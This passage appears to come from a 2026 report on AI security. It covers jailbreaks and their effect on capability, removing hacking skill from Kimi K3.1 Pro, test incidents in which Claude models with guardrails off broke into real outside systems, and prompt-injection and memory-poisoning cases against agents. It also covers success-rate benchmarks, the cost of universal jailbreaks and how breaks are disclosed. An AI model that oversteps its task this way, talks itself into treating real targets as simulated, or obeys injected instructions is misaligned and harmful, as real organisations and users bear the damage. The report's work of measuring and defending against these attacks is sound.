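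I'd treat the 40% as a rough figure that could be too high or too low. The agents kept dropping the disguise that the researchers had told them to use, which a monitor would have noticed. Keeping it up the whole time would probably have reduced their performance further. But the researchers adapted these jailbreaks from ones meant for single questions, and a determined attacker might find a version that reduces performance less.

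### Hiding an ability and removing it

Safety training and classifiers make a model's dangerous abilities harder to reach but don't remove them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's researchers trained away the refusals of gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, without harming its abilities, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in dangerous fields. The retrained model still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on the company's own tests. On tests of biological risk, it scored about level with or marginally above the best open-weight models. People who can retrain a model like this don't need a jailbreak, so they avoid the loss of ability that jailbreaks can cause.

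A developer can instead try to keep the ability out of the model by leaving the relevant material out of its training. Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights have been public since November 2026. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training.

Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that during that extra training, Moonshot noticed the model steadily improving at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company traced this to security-related text in the training data and security exercises among the practice tasks, so it removed both and kept the general coding work. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes Moonshot's aim of not releasing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

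Moonshot also trained a comparison version without the cuts, which makes this a rare direct test of the method. Its in-house exam uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the program itself, and has three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results:

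| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (rival open model) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the security material from the extra training lowered K3's score by 9.5 points, or about 10% of what it would have scored otherwise. That is about the same as the average tax on Opus 4.6, though the tests are too different for a close comparison. With the security material included, the extra training would have raised K3's score by 57 points, so removing it took away only about a sixth of the gain. The rest probably came from general coding skill, since understanding a program well enough to repair it is most of what someone needs to break it. Moonshot can't remove that skill without making the model worse at the job people want it for.

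The cuts put Moonshot's K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's open model, so an attacker who already has DeepSeek's model gains little from K3.1 Pro, at least on this exam. But K3.1 Pro is still far better at hacking than K3 was.

Removing an ability is also only useful if attackers can't restore it, and the evidence on whether they can is mixed. *DETER* (2026), a paper about making models harder to tamper with, cites work by O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered out data on biological threats and found that the filtering could withstand extensive retraining by attackers. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite for models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The researchers reversed the filtering at relatively low cost. They thought the result dangerous enough to withhold their models, filtered data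 and retraining code, and they also recommend controlling access to models and data.

*DETER* also cites Rathi and Radford, who found that filtering suppresses an ability less well if it starts late in training. Moonshot made its cuts in the later stages, when K3 could already solve a third of the tasks, so they were probably less effective than cuts from the beginning would have been.

Removing an ability from a model also takes it away from honest users, so the hospital's tester gets the same weakened K3.1 Pro as the thief. Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos avoids this, but it prevents misuse only if the guardrails hold.

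### Models at full strength

Cybersecurity tests in 2026 unintentionally showed what capable models do when those guardrails are off. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment of the three known break-ins by its models into real outside systems, and of a fourth it had since found. The testers had switched off the cyber guardrails rather than jailbreaking the models, as is standard when measuring what a model can do. The models therefore worked at full ability, with no jailbreak tax. Their instructions also wrongly stated that they had no internet access, and only their own judgment and the testers' faulty isolation protected real targets.

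Each model attempted a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

- Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet and planted a malicious package in PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security firms that scan new packages, but one leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.
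- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it worked out that they were real. When Anthropic replayed the episode from earlier points, the model usually carried on.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

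The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, far longer than any multiple-choice question takes. This suggests how much a model could do after a jailbreak that did not reduce its ability. The incidents are rare, though. Anthropic found the first three by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and a later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing as serious beyond the four.

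Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was simulated. It now sees biased reasoning and recklessness in them. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time during the incident.

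Mythos 5 still showed some restraint, though it was weak. In replays where it was told explicitly that the host was on the public internet, it never went ahead with the original upload, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when given immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier. This matters for jailbreaks because a criminal would not send such reminders.

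Other companies' tests went wrong in similar ways. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI's usual safeguards were also off, as part of its testing procedure, during an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Anthropic, the testers in the British government's test of Mythos 5 had deliberately given the model internet access.

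The missing guardrails would probably have helped prevent these incidents. OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. A separate monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it also accepted the model's description of the internet as simulated.

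## What injected instructions can make an agent do

No outsider was steering the models in those test incidents, but a prompt injection lets an outsider steer an agent that is working for someone else, even when the agent's guardrails are on and its values are good. The damage depends on how often the agent follows the injected instructions and what it is able to do.

### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

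Suppose a billing clerk at the hospital asks an email assistant to summarize the morning's messages. The software around the model combines the developer's standing rules, a list of available tools and the clerk's request into one text. The model replies with a request to open the inbox, and the software opens it and adds the emails to the end of the text. The model then chooses its next step based on the whole text. If a stranger's email includes a sentence addressed to AI assistants, that sentence is now in the same text as the clerk's request.

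Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, a test of injections against a working agent, set this out formally. At any step the context *C* has four parts: the developer's rules, the user's request, the agent's own history, and whatever has arrived from outside. Then

*x* = Γ(*C*) and *u* = Π(*x*)

where Γ turns the four parts into a single sequence *x*, and Π is the model, which picks the next action *u*. Only the rules and the request carry authority. But *u* depends on *x* and nothing else, so the model can respect that authority only by working out from the sequence who wrote each passage. The source labels that developers add are part of the sequence too, and a model can give them too little weight.

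Databases once had a similar weakness. Programmers fixed it by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never runs data as a command. Language models have no reliable equivalent, partly because users want agents to act on what they read. A clerk who tells an assistant to deal with a supplier's questions wants it to take some direction from the supplier's email, within limits the clerk never spells out. In the LivePI tests, agents often followed planted directions that were mixed in with the legitimate steps of a longer task.

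If the model follows the planted sentence, the software carries out the action using the clerk's login. The mail server receives a valid request from the clerk's account and would normally accept it.

### The agent's permissions limit the harm

An injection can only redirect the powers an agent already has, so the worst possible harm depends on what the agent can read, change and send. The clerk's assistant is an invented example, but it shows how quickly that harm can grow.

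If an assistant can only read the inbox and show the clerk a summary, a stranger's email can still make that summary false. The summary might leave out a patient's complaint, or report that a supplier has changed its bank account. This could cost the hospital money, but only if the clerk acts on the summary without checking the original message. The assistant can't leak patients' letters because it can't send anything.

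If the assistant can also send email, the stranger can have it forward the patients' letters and write to colleagues from the clerk's address, which they trust. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, calls the combination that makes this theft possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three stops the theft.

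If the assistant can also make payments, it can pay a forged invoice. If the bank lets the clerk pay up to $10,000 without a second signature, each forged invoice can cost the hospital that much, and the total loss depends on how many go through before someone notices. The clerk can correct a false summary by reading the original email, but the hospital may never get back the money it paid.

People already give agents much of this access. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* quotes a survey by the investment firm Menlo, which found that 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% to financial accounts.

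Permissions are a useful limit only if the owner knows what they allow. An assistant that can read mail and open web addresses may look read-only, but a request to a website can carry data to whoever runs the site. AI browsers, which have a built-in assistant that clicks and types for the user, have particularly wide permissions. Ordinary browsers stop one website from reading another's data, but Callahan, a writer at Forkast, points out that AI browsers remove this barrier so the assistant can work across sites. An injection on one page can then reach any other site where the user is logged in.

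### What researchers got agents to do in 2026

Salt Labs, a security research group, tested Manus, a popular AI agent, by emailing hidden instructions to a Gmail account connected to it. According to TechRadar, Manus flagged the first attempt as malicious and told the account's owner. But the researchers noticed it had started to follow the email and had stopped only because a security mechanism judged the action dangerous. They then sent a disguised, harmless test program. Manus ran it on its server while decoding the message and warned the owner only afterwards. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the attack no longer works.

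The leak from xAI's chatbot Grok was more serious, and xAI was slower to deal with it. Rony Utevsky of the security firm Adversa AI found that when a user asked Grok to summarize a malicious web page, Grok sent the user's chat history to the attacker without the user clicking anything or seeing a warning. The page's instructions were in a form that text filters could not read. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) reports that the firm told xAI in June and that the attack still worked on August 19. Adversa AI sells security for agents and has withheld the working attack. Withholding it is responsible but makes the result harder to check. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that a similar attack earlier the same week made Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal a password.

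Four more findings came out within about ten days in July. They are quite different, and only one is a prompt injection as this report uses the term, though Constantin argues that the same flaw lies behind all four.

- Manifold Security found that another browser extension could forge a user's click and set Anthropic's Claude for Chrome to work on the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Nothing misled the model here, because the software around it never checked that the click was real.
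- A team led by Yechao Zhang and Shiqian Zhao showed that one email could plant a false memory in a personal agent. This is the injection.
- One finding concerned poisoned weights, meaning a model that someone has tampered with before the user gets it.
- The last was a survey of connectors, the add-ons that link a model to outside services and can gain new tools.

Anthropic and Manifold disagree about whether the Chrome flaw is fixed. In May, after an earlier finding, Anthropic restricted outside callers to a fixed set of tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) reports that Anthropic closed Manifold's two reports as resolved, although the patch changed what an extension could request but not who could make requests. According to TechRadar, Anthropic classed the second report as informational on the grounds that only its own systems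 set the relevant parameter. Manifold found the relevant code unchanged eight releases later. An attacker would first need the victim to install a rogue extension. In the default mode, The Hacker News (2026) explains, the user also has to approve the forged task, but in "Act without asking" mode it runs immediately.

In the broadest demonstration, on August 5 at the Black Hat security conference, Zenity Labs hijacked five AI browsers or browser assistants using ordinary content such as emails and calendar invitations. Notebookcheck lists them as Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot Edge. In Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, a single email led to a full account takeover. Some vendors declined to patch, according to Callahan. This may be because a patch for one attack leaves the underlying weakness in place. Google took a similar position in 2025 with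 Antigravity, its coding tool. According to Willison, it listed data theft and code execution through injection as known issues, so people who reported them could not claim a reward.

### How often injections succeed

Demonstrations show that an attack can work, but not how often it does. Measured success rates vary widely, and much of the variation comes from how many attempts the attacker gets.

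LivePI is one of the more realistic measurements of how often a single injection attempt succeeds. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, on a real server with test accounts for email, chat and code, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. They tried 169 attacks on each of five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. An attack counted as successful only if the planted content influenced the agent and the attacker's goal was achieved. Between 10.7% and 29.6% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

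All 15 attacks through group chats worked on every model, which inflates those totals. Of the other 154 attacks, about 3 worked on the most resistant model and about 35 on the least resistant. Zhao and colleagues note that an agent's software can present chat messages to the model in the position meant for instructions. If that is why the group chat attacks worked, the fix belongs in the software, and a better-trained model might not help much.

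Repeated attempts can make an injection much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, reported that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

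The attacker needed 200 attempts to reach a success rate of about 79%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight would have been enough, since 1 − 0.822⁸ ≈ 0.79. The agent therefore seems to resist almost every attempt in some situations and fail quickly in others, and an attacker gains most from finding the situations where it fails quickly.

Newer models do much better, though not all of them. Gray Swan, a security company, runs a public tracker of AI safety tests, including prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the best and worst results, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds the figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Its "k=5" appears to mean five attempts per case.

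| Attempts | Setting | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Live personal agent | Five models from early 2026 | 10.7% to 29.6% |
| 1 | Operating a computer screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% |
| 5 | Long business tasks | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% |
| 5 | Long business tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% |
| 5 | Long business tasks | Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% |
| 5 | Long business tasks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% |
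| 15 | Gray Swan's test | Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% |
| 15 | Gray Swan's test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% |
| 15 | Gray Swan's test | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% |
| 200 | Operating a computer screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% |

The order of the two leaders is uncertain because PromptArmor gives margins of error of ±4.2 percentage points for Fable 5.2 and ±3.8 for GPT-6 Astra. The gap between them and Kimi K3.1 Pro is far too large to be chance. Extra training made Kimi K3.1 Pro much better at hacking, but it was easier to hijack than its predecessor K3, against which 31.4% of the attacks succeeded.

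Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July. The Decoder reports that injections failed in all 129 browser scenarios in the company's own tests, and that on a Gray Swan test the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Even if future attacks resemble those 129 scenarios, which they may not, zero successes in 129 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. Zenity hijacked Claude in Chrome only weeks after the release, though that test may have used an older model.

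How the instructions arrive also matters. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the model had low failure rates when the attack came directly through the chat and higher ones when it came through tools and outside content. The higher rate is the relevant one for the clerk, because its attacker can only write to the inbox.

### Memories and other agents

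Many agents now keep notes about their users from one conversation to the next, and an injected instruction can end up in those notes. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes the sequence in general terms. A user asks an agent a harmless question about an outside document, and the agent saves a rule planted in the document as though it were the user's own preference. In a later conversation, the user asks for a calendar event, and the agent adds the attacker's account to the guest list. The paper also covers email, shared documents and forms.

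The email attack in Constantin's list did this without the victim noticing. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) allowed the attacker only one email and no feedback from the agent, and the attacker also had to keep the agent from mentioning the new memory in its reply. No single patch removes the weakness, because it lies in how such agents decide what to remember.

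An injected instruction is worse if the agent saves it to memory. The attacker needs to succeed only once, and the instruction can then affect every later task that retrieves it. The harm appears in a conversation that contains nothing suspicious, so a user who rereads that conversation won't find the cause. The attack can also get around limits on permissions, because an agent might read a risky document in a session where it cannot send anything, then follow the saved instruction in a session where it can.

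Proposed defences check memories when the agent saves them, when it uses them, or both. *MemSentry* (2026) checks the source of a candidate memory and how much authority that source has before letting the agent store it. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) combines a policy on what the agent saves with a screen on what it later retrieves, and reports that this sharply cut the success of the paper's own attack while keeping the agent useful. Both approaches are sensible, although attacks are easiest to stop when the designers of the defence already know them.

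Injections can also pass from one agent to another. One way to protect an agent is to have a restricted helper read its email. The helper cannot run code, open files or use the network, and can only pass a summary to the main agent. Using OpenClaw, the security researcher veganmosfet (2026) showed that an instruction could travel in that summary and that the main agent would carry it out, because it treated the summary as trusted. The harm an injection can do is therefore limited by what the agents can do together.

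An agent can even write the injection itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of the UK institute's 43 test runs. In one case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. According to LMG Security's *AI vs. AI* (2026), the agent worked out that an AI assistant helped run the project and wrote text for that assistant that humans could not see. The cyber safeguards were off, so the case is weak evidence about ordinary use. But nobody had told the model to do this, which shows that a capable agent can think of the technique.

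### Limiting permissions or training the model

Developers can train a model to resist injections, which makes it less likely to obey them, or limit what the agent may do, which reduces the damage when it does obey. If a determined attacker has a 2% chance of success against the clerk's assistant, with its $10,000 payment limit, the expected loss is $200. If the hospital instead caps unapproved payments at $100 in total and uses a much worse model that obeys half the time, the expected loss is $50. These figures are invented, but they show why many security specialists start with permissions. A payment cap also limits losses from attacks nobody has thought of yet, whereas a success rate covers only attacks already tried.

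LivePI offers some evidence for this approach. Zhao and colleagues added a filter on incoming text and a gate that checks each action before the agent performs it, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the combination stopped every tested attack that would otherwise have reached its goal. It interrupted about nine of 899 actions (1%) in harmless work. That low interruption rate is encouraging, but Zhao and colleagues tailored the defence to their own benchmark and warn against treating it as a general guarantee.

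Limits have drawbacks that training does not. The clerk's assistant has to send emails to be useful, and no permission setting can allow proper replies while blocking those that give away too much. Adversa AI recommends checking actions whose details come from outside content. This works well for an agent that rarely needs to act on what it reads, but an email assistant bases almost every reply on an incoming message, so the checks would delay much of its normal work.

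Asking the user to approve each action is another compromise, but some users will turn on "Act without asking" because the approval box annoys them, and others will click through it. Malwarebytes points out that the victim of the Chrome flaw might see only a brief permission prompt that looks normal.

Training keeps the agent useful, and this defence has clearly improved. OpenAI gave ChatGPT Atlas a model trained against attacks and set up what it calls a "rapid response loop" to find and fix new ones, ITPro reports. In PromptArmor's test, attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.6% against its successor GPT-6 Astra, although the test can't show how much of the improvement came from training against injections. In August 2025 Willison (2025) quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks".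 Schneier's claim sounds more alarmist now that the best models resist more than nine in ten attacks in these tests, but it is still true if "secure" means that attacks never work. OpenAI told users in December 2025 that some attacks on AI browsers will probably persist, according to Fortune (2025).

The stronger argument is for using limits wherever an action is expensive or hard to undo, and relying on training for everyday actions. Willison, for example, advises giving coding agents only passwords and keys for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief who gets them gains little. Such limits would also have reduced the damage in the cybersecurity tests, where the models went too far without any injected instructions.

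## How breaks are found and reported

Almost every repair, apart from limiting an agent's permissions, has to wait until somebody finds the break and reports it to someone who can fix it. That can take from a few hours to most of a year, depending largely on who finds it.

### Who learns first

Developers can find breaks first, because they can attack a model before anyone else has it. They use their own staff, outside firms such as Trajectory Labs, and hired specialists. In the summer of 2025 an AI company had David Relman, a microbiologist and biosecurity expert at Stanford University, test a chatbot before its release. One evening it told him how to plan a massacre, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). The company could have known within a day, but the public found out in April 2026. The delay probably harms nobody if the company fixes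 a break like this before launch, but outsiders still can't tell how many such breaks there were or whether the fixes worked.

Government institutes also report breaks to the developer before telling the public. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) describes how his team at the UK AI Security Institute found attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and on Anthropic's classifiers, reported them, and worked with both companies on fixes. With an open-weight model there may be very little time for this, because a fix can't reach copies people have already downloaded. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study.

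Some developers pay outsiders for breaks through bounty programmes. Here too, the developer learns of a break first and may be the only one who ever does. OpenAI and Anthropic require participants in their bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks to sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI.

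Software can now search for breaks with no expert involved. Whoever runs it, which could be a company, an academic or a criminal, learns first of any break it finds. Only some of them will report what they find.

Some hobbyists post jailbreaks on social media within hours of a model's launch, so the developer learns of them at the same time as any criminals who follow the account. These breaks are often minor. Davies explains that developers put most of their effort into a narrow set of dangerous requests, such as those about biological weapons. A new model can therefore look robust in its developer's own report while people online quickly get it to produce something toxic.

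Business partners can find breaks just as quickly and report them with much less publicity. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's guardrails in June 2026, soon after its launch. A partner of that size has its own security staff and can go straight to the developer, so other customers may hear nothing unless the break has visible consequences.

When a criminal finds a break, the developer may not learn of it until it notices the misuse in its logs, and the public usually hears later still. In September 2026 Anthropic published a long report on eight months of misuse of its models (The New York Times, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). The earliest cases may have been eight months old by then, though Anthropic could have closed those accounts long before. Breaks that monitoring misses don't appear in any report, and nobody knows how many there are.

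A break can also go unfixed long after people know about it. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In their tests, low-skilled attackers succeeded at least 98% of the time in every domain.

### What it costs to find a universal jailbreak

Discoveries like these don't allow a fair comparison between companies, because attackers choose different models, requests and methods. In July 2026 FAR.AI finished running the same attacks on models from four companies.

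For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started with 67 known techniques, most of which they adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Software can combine these techniques in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tried 1,000 combinations that the software picked at random and 500 that an experienced red-teamer chose.

They had 360 harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so they tested in stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests in a domain and kept it if it worked on at least four. They then tried it on 24 new requests and kept it if it worked on at least half. They ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain and counted those that met the 75% threshold as universal jailbreaks.

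| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |

About one in 16 random combinations was a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, as were more than three quarters of the expert's combinations. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that the cost fell to $24 for cyberattacks alone. The expert mostly succeeded on the same models and domains as the random search, but more often. Across the ten pairings of the two weaker models with a domain, the two sets of success rates had a correlation of 0.93. A cheap search by an unskilled person is therefore a fairly good guide to where a model's guardrails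 are weak.

The dollar figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They are useful for comparing models, but a criminal starting from nothing would pay more. The researchers checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct, so the prices don't account for any jailbreak tax. They doubt that accounting for it would change the ranking, because the gap between the models is so large.

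The counts are more likely to be too low than too high. On 600 answers that people had also graded, FAR.AI's automated graders counted only 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks as successes, but 23.6% of the successful ones as failures. If the graders missed successes at the same rate for every kind of answer, a combination would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The rate probably varies, since some kinds of answer are harder to grade than others, but the test very likely missed some universal jailbreaks.

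For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, $14,000 is only a lower bound. When 1,000 random combinations all fail, the share that works is probably below about 0.3%, so as many as 300,000 of the 100 million combinations that FAR.AI sampled from could still be working jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which can be especially effective against the strongest models but cost far more to run.

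Someone found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote on August 3 that it had gotten the model to help with cyberattacks. Gleave also co-wrote the leaderboard, so their report is not a rival's criticism of its method.

Rankings can reverse when testers choose different attacks. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models out of 100 on three sets of attacks. Grok 4.1 scored 99 and 97 on two of them but only 38 on the third, whose attacks adapt to the model's replies. Two versions of Qwen3.5, Alibaba's open-weight model, scored higher overall than Claude 4.5 and GPT-5, but Qwen3.5's scores apply only to unmodified copies.

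### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which Davies calls a rough metric. By December 2025 his team had broken every model it had tried to break. One model took about 10 minutes to break with an attack that was already public, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours.

His team needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, but about 10 minutes to get the same model to help with other harmful subjects. Across companies, the time needed for the latest models ranged from roughly 30 minutes to five hours.

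Davies attributes the improvement to money and effort, because smarter models are not much harder to break. In a public competition the institute ran with Gray Swan, a model's general ability explained just under 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. FAR.AI's results fit this. When xAI replaced Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5, biological jailbreaks among the expert's combinations fell from ten to zero, while the other four domains stayed about as weak or got weaker. If general ability had been the cause, all five domains should have improved. Timm and colleagues think that Anthropic's and OpenAI's lead comes from more than a year of work on layered defences.

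A perfect record of breaking models mainly shows what a skilled team can do with enough time, and it doesn't mean guardrails are useless. Davies's team had been doing this for two years, and few criminals have that much practice. Increasing the time needed to break a model from 10 minutes to seven hours would stop many casual attackers and give the developer more time to detect the rest through monitoring.

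Anyone who can hire the right person would still pay only $2,100 for seven hours of work at a hypothetical $300 an hour, well below FAR.AI's floor of $14,000. The institute's figures are for models from 2025, and newer ones may take much longer. But FAR.AI's floor applies to one method of searching, and an expert may have a cheaper one. Davies also expects attackers to keep improving, as his own team did each time the defences got better.

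### Many harmful answers without a reusable key

Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, seems at first to contradict FAR.AI's good result for Anthropic. Franco used one AI model to attack others with 7,826 harmful requests. Five AI judges, each from a different company, then read every apparent success, and Franco counted an answer as harmful only if at least four agreed. Opus 4.8 gave 1,315 harmful answers and Fable 5 gave 620. Fable 5.1, which Franco added months later, gave 1,282.

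These totals can't be compared directly because Franco made roughly 67,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 66,000 on Fable 5, but only 15,652 on Fable 5.1, which faced two of the four types of attack. The success rates for each type give a better comparison.

| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts that adapt to the model's replies, exploring many versions | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
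| Repeated attempts that adapt to the model's replies, refining one version | 7.7% | 4.7% (partial run) | not run |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

Fixed disguises almost never worked, which is consistent with the high scores that some models get on older sets of attacks. Fable 5.1 did worst on both attacks that all three models faced. But Franco had switched to a newer attacker model by then, so a stronger attacker may explain some of the difference.

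The absolute numbers also depend on the judges. Across the five judges, the share of reviewed answers labeled harmful ranged from 20% to 66.5%. The same panel judged all three Claude models, so the comparison between them is more reliable than any single rate.

Franco counted individual answers, whereas FAR.AI was looking for a jailbreak that could be reused across requests. In the adaptive attacks, the attacking model writes new prompts for each request, and a prompt that gets one answer may fail on the next. The best attack worked on 5% of requests to Fable 5, so someone with ten questions could expect about 0.5 answers on average. With a universal jailbreak by FAR.AI's definition, the same person could expect at least seven. Fable 5 can therefore give hundreds of harmful answers even if no universal jailbreak for it is known.

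The two studies also used different kinds of requests. FAR.AI's all concerned weapons or cyberattacks, while Franco's ranged from malware to trademark misuse and bad medical advice. Attempts to get help with exploit development and ransomware almost never worked on either Fable model, but worked more often on Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, where persuasive rewording worked on 45.6% of requests. This is roughly what one would expect if Anthropic had put its strongest classifiers on biology and cybersecurity and relied mostly on safety training elsewhere.

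Some harms need only one answer from a model. A weapons project may take dozens of steps, but a fraudster may need only a single convincing letter. For such harms, FAR.AI's test could make a model look safer than it is. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8 in its tests, yet Franco's strongest attack worked on 18.6% of requests about harm to children.

### Where a finder can report a break

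A researcher who finds a serious jailbreak often has no good way to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, that route is the bounty program. The researcher has to be accepted into the program, sign the NDA and submit the finding to the company, which grades it by rules the researcher can't see.

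Anthropic's NDA bars researchers from publishing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. Both companies' terms leave unclear whether a researcher may warn a competitor whose model has the same weakness. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

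Anthropic runs a more open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit one without an NDA, tell other affected companies and publish at a time agreed with Anthropic, though the programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference, since Anthropic set the programme up after the US government's intervention over Fable 5. Their explanation is plausible, but the difference could also arise because a company has more reason to keep biological findings secret. Instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous, while a cyber flaw loses much of its value once somebody patches the software.

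Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either have no programme for reporting flaws or exclude jailbreaks from it. Google says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on the feedback tools in its products instead. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, the thumbs-down button gave no acknowledgement, and neither the button nor the legal complaint form had a place to describe a jailbreak method. They dispute Google's reason, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after only a few examples.

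In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Adversa AI had a similar experience when it reported the Grok leak to the company.

Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a known danger could help someone who later sues a company for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this gives companies an incentive to leave reports unanswered. Their suggestion is hard to test, because outsiders can't tell whether a company ignored a report for legal reasons or because it was short of staff.

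Both writers have a stake in this. Barton-Cooper was met with that silence, and Gleave's organization tests models for many developers. Their claims about the programmes' terms are easier to check than their claims about the companies' motives.

### Mindgard's report on Kimi

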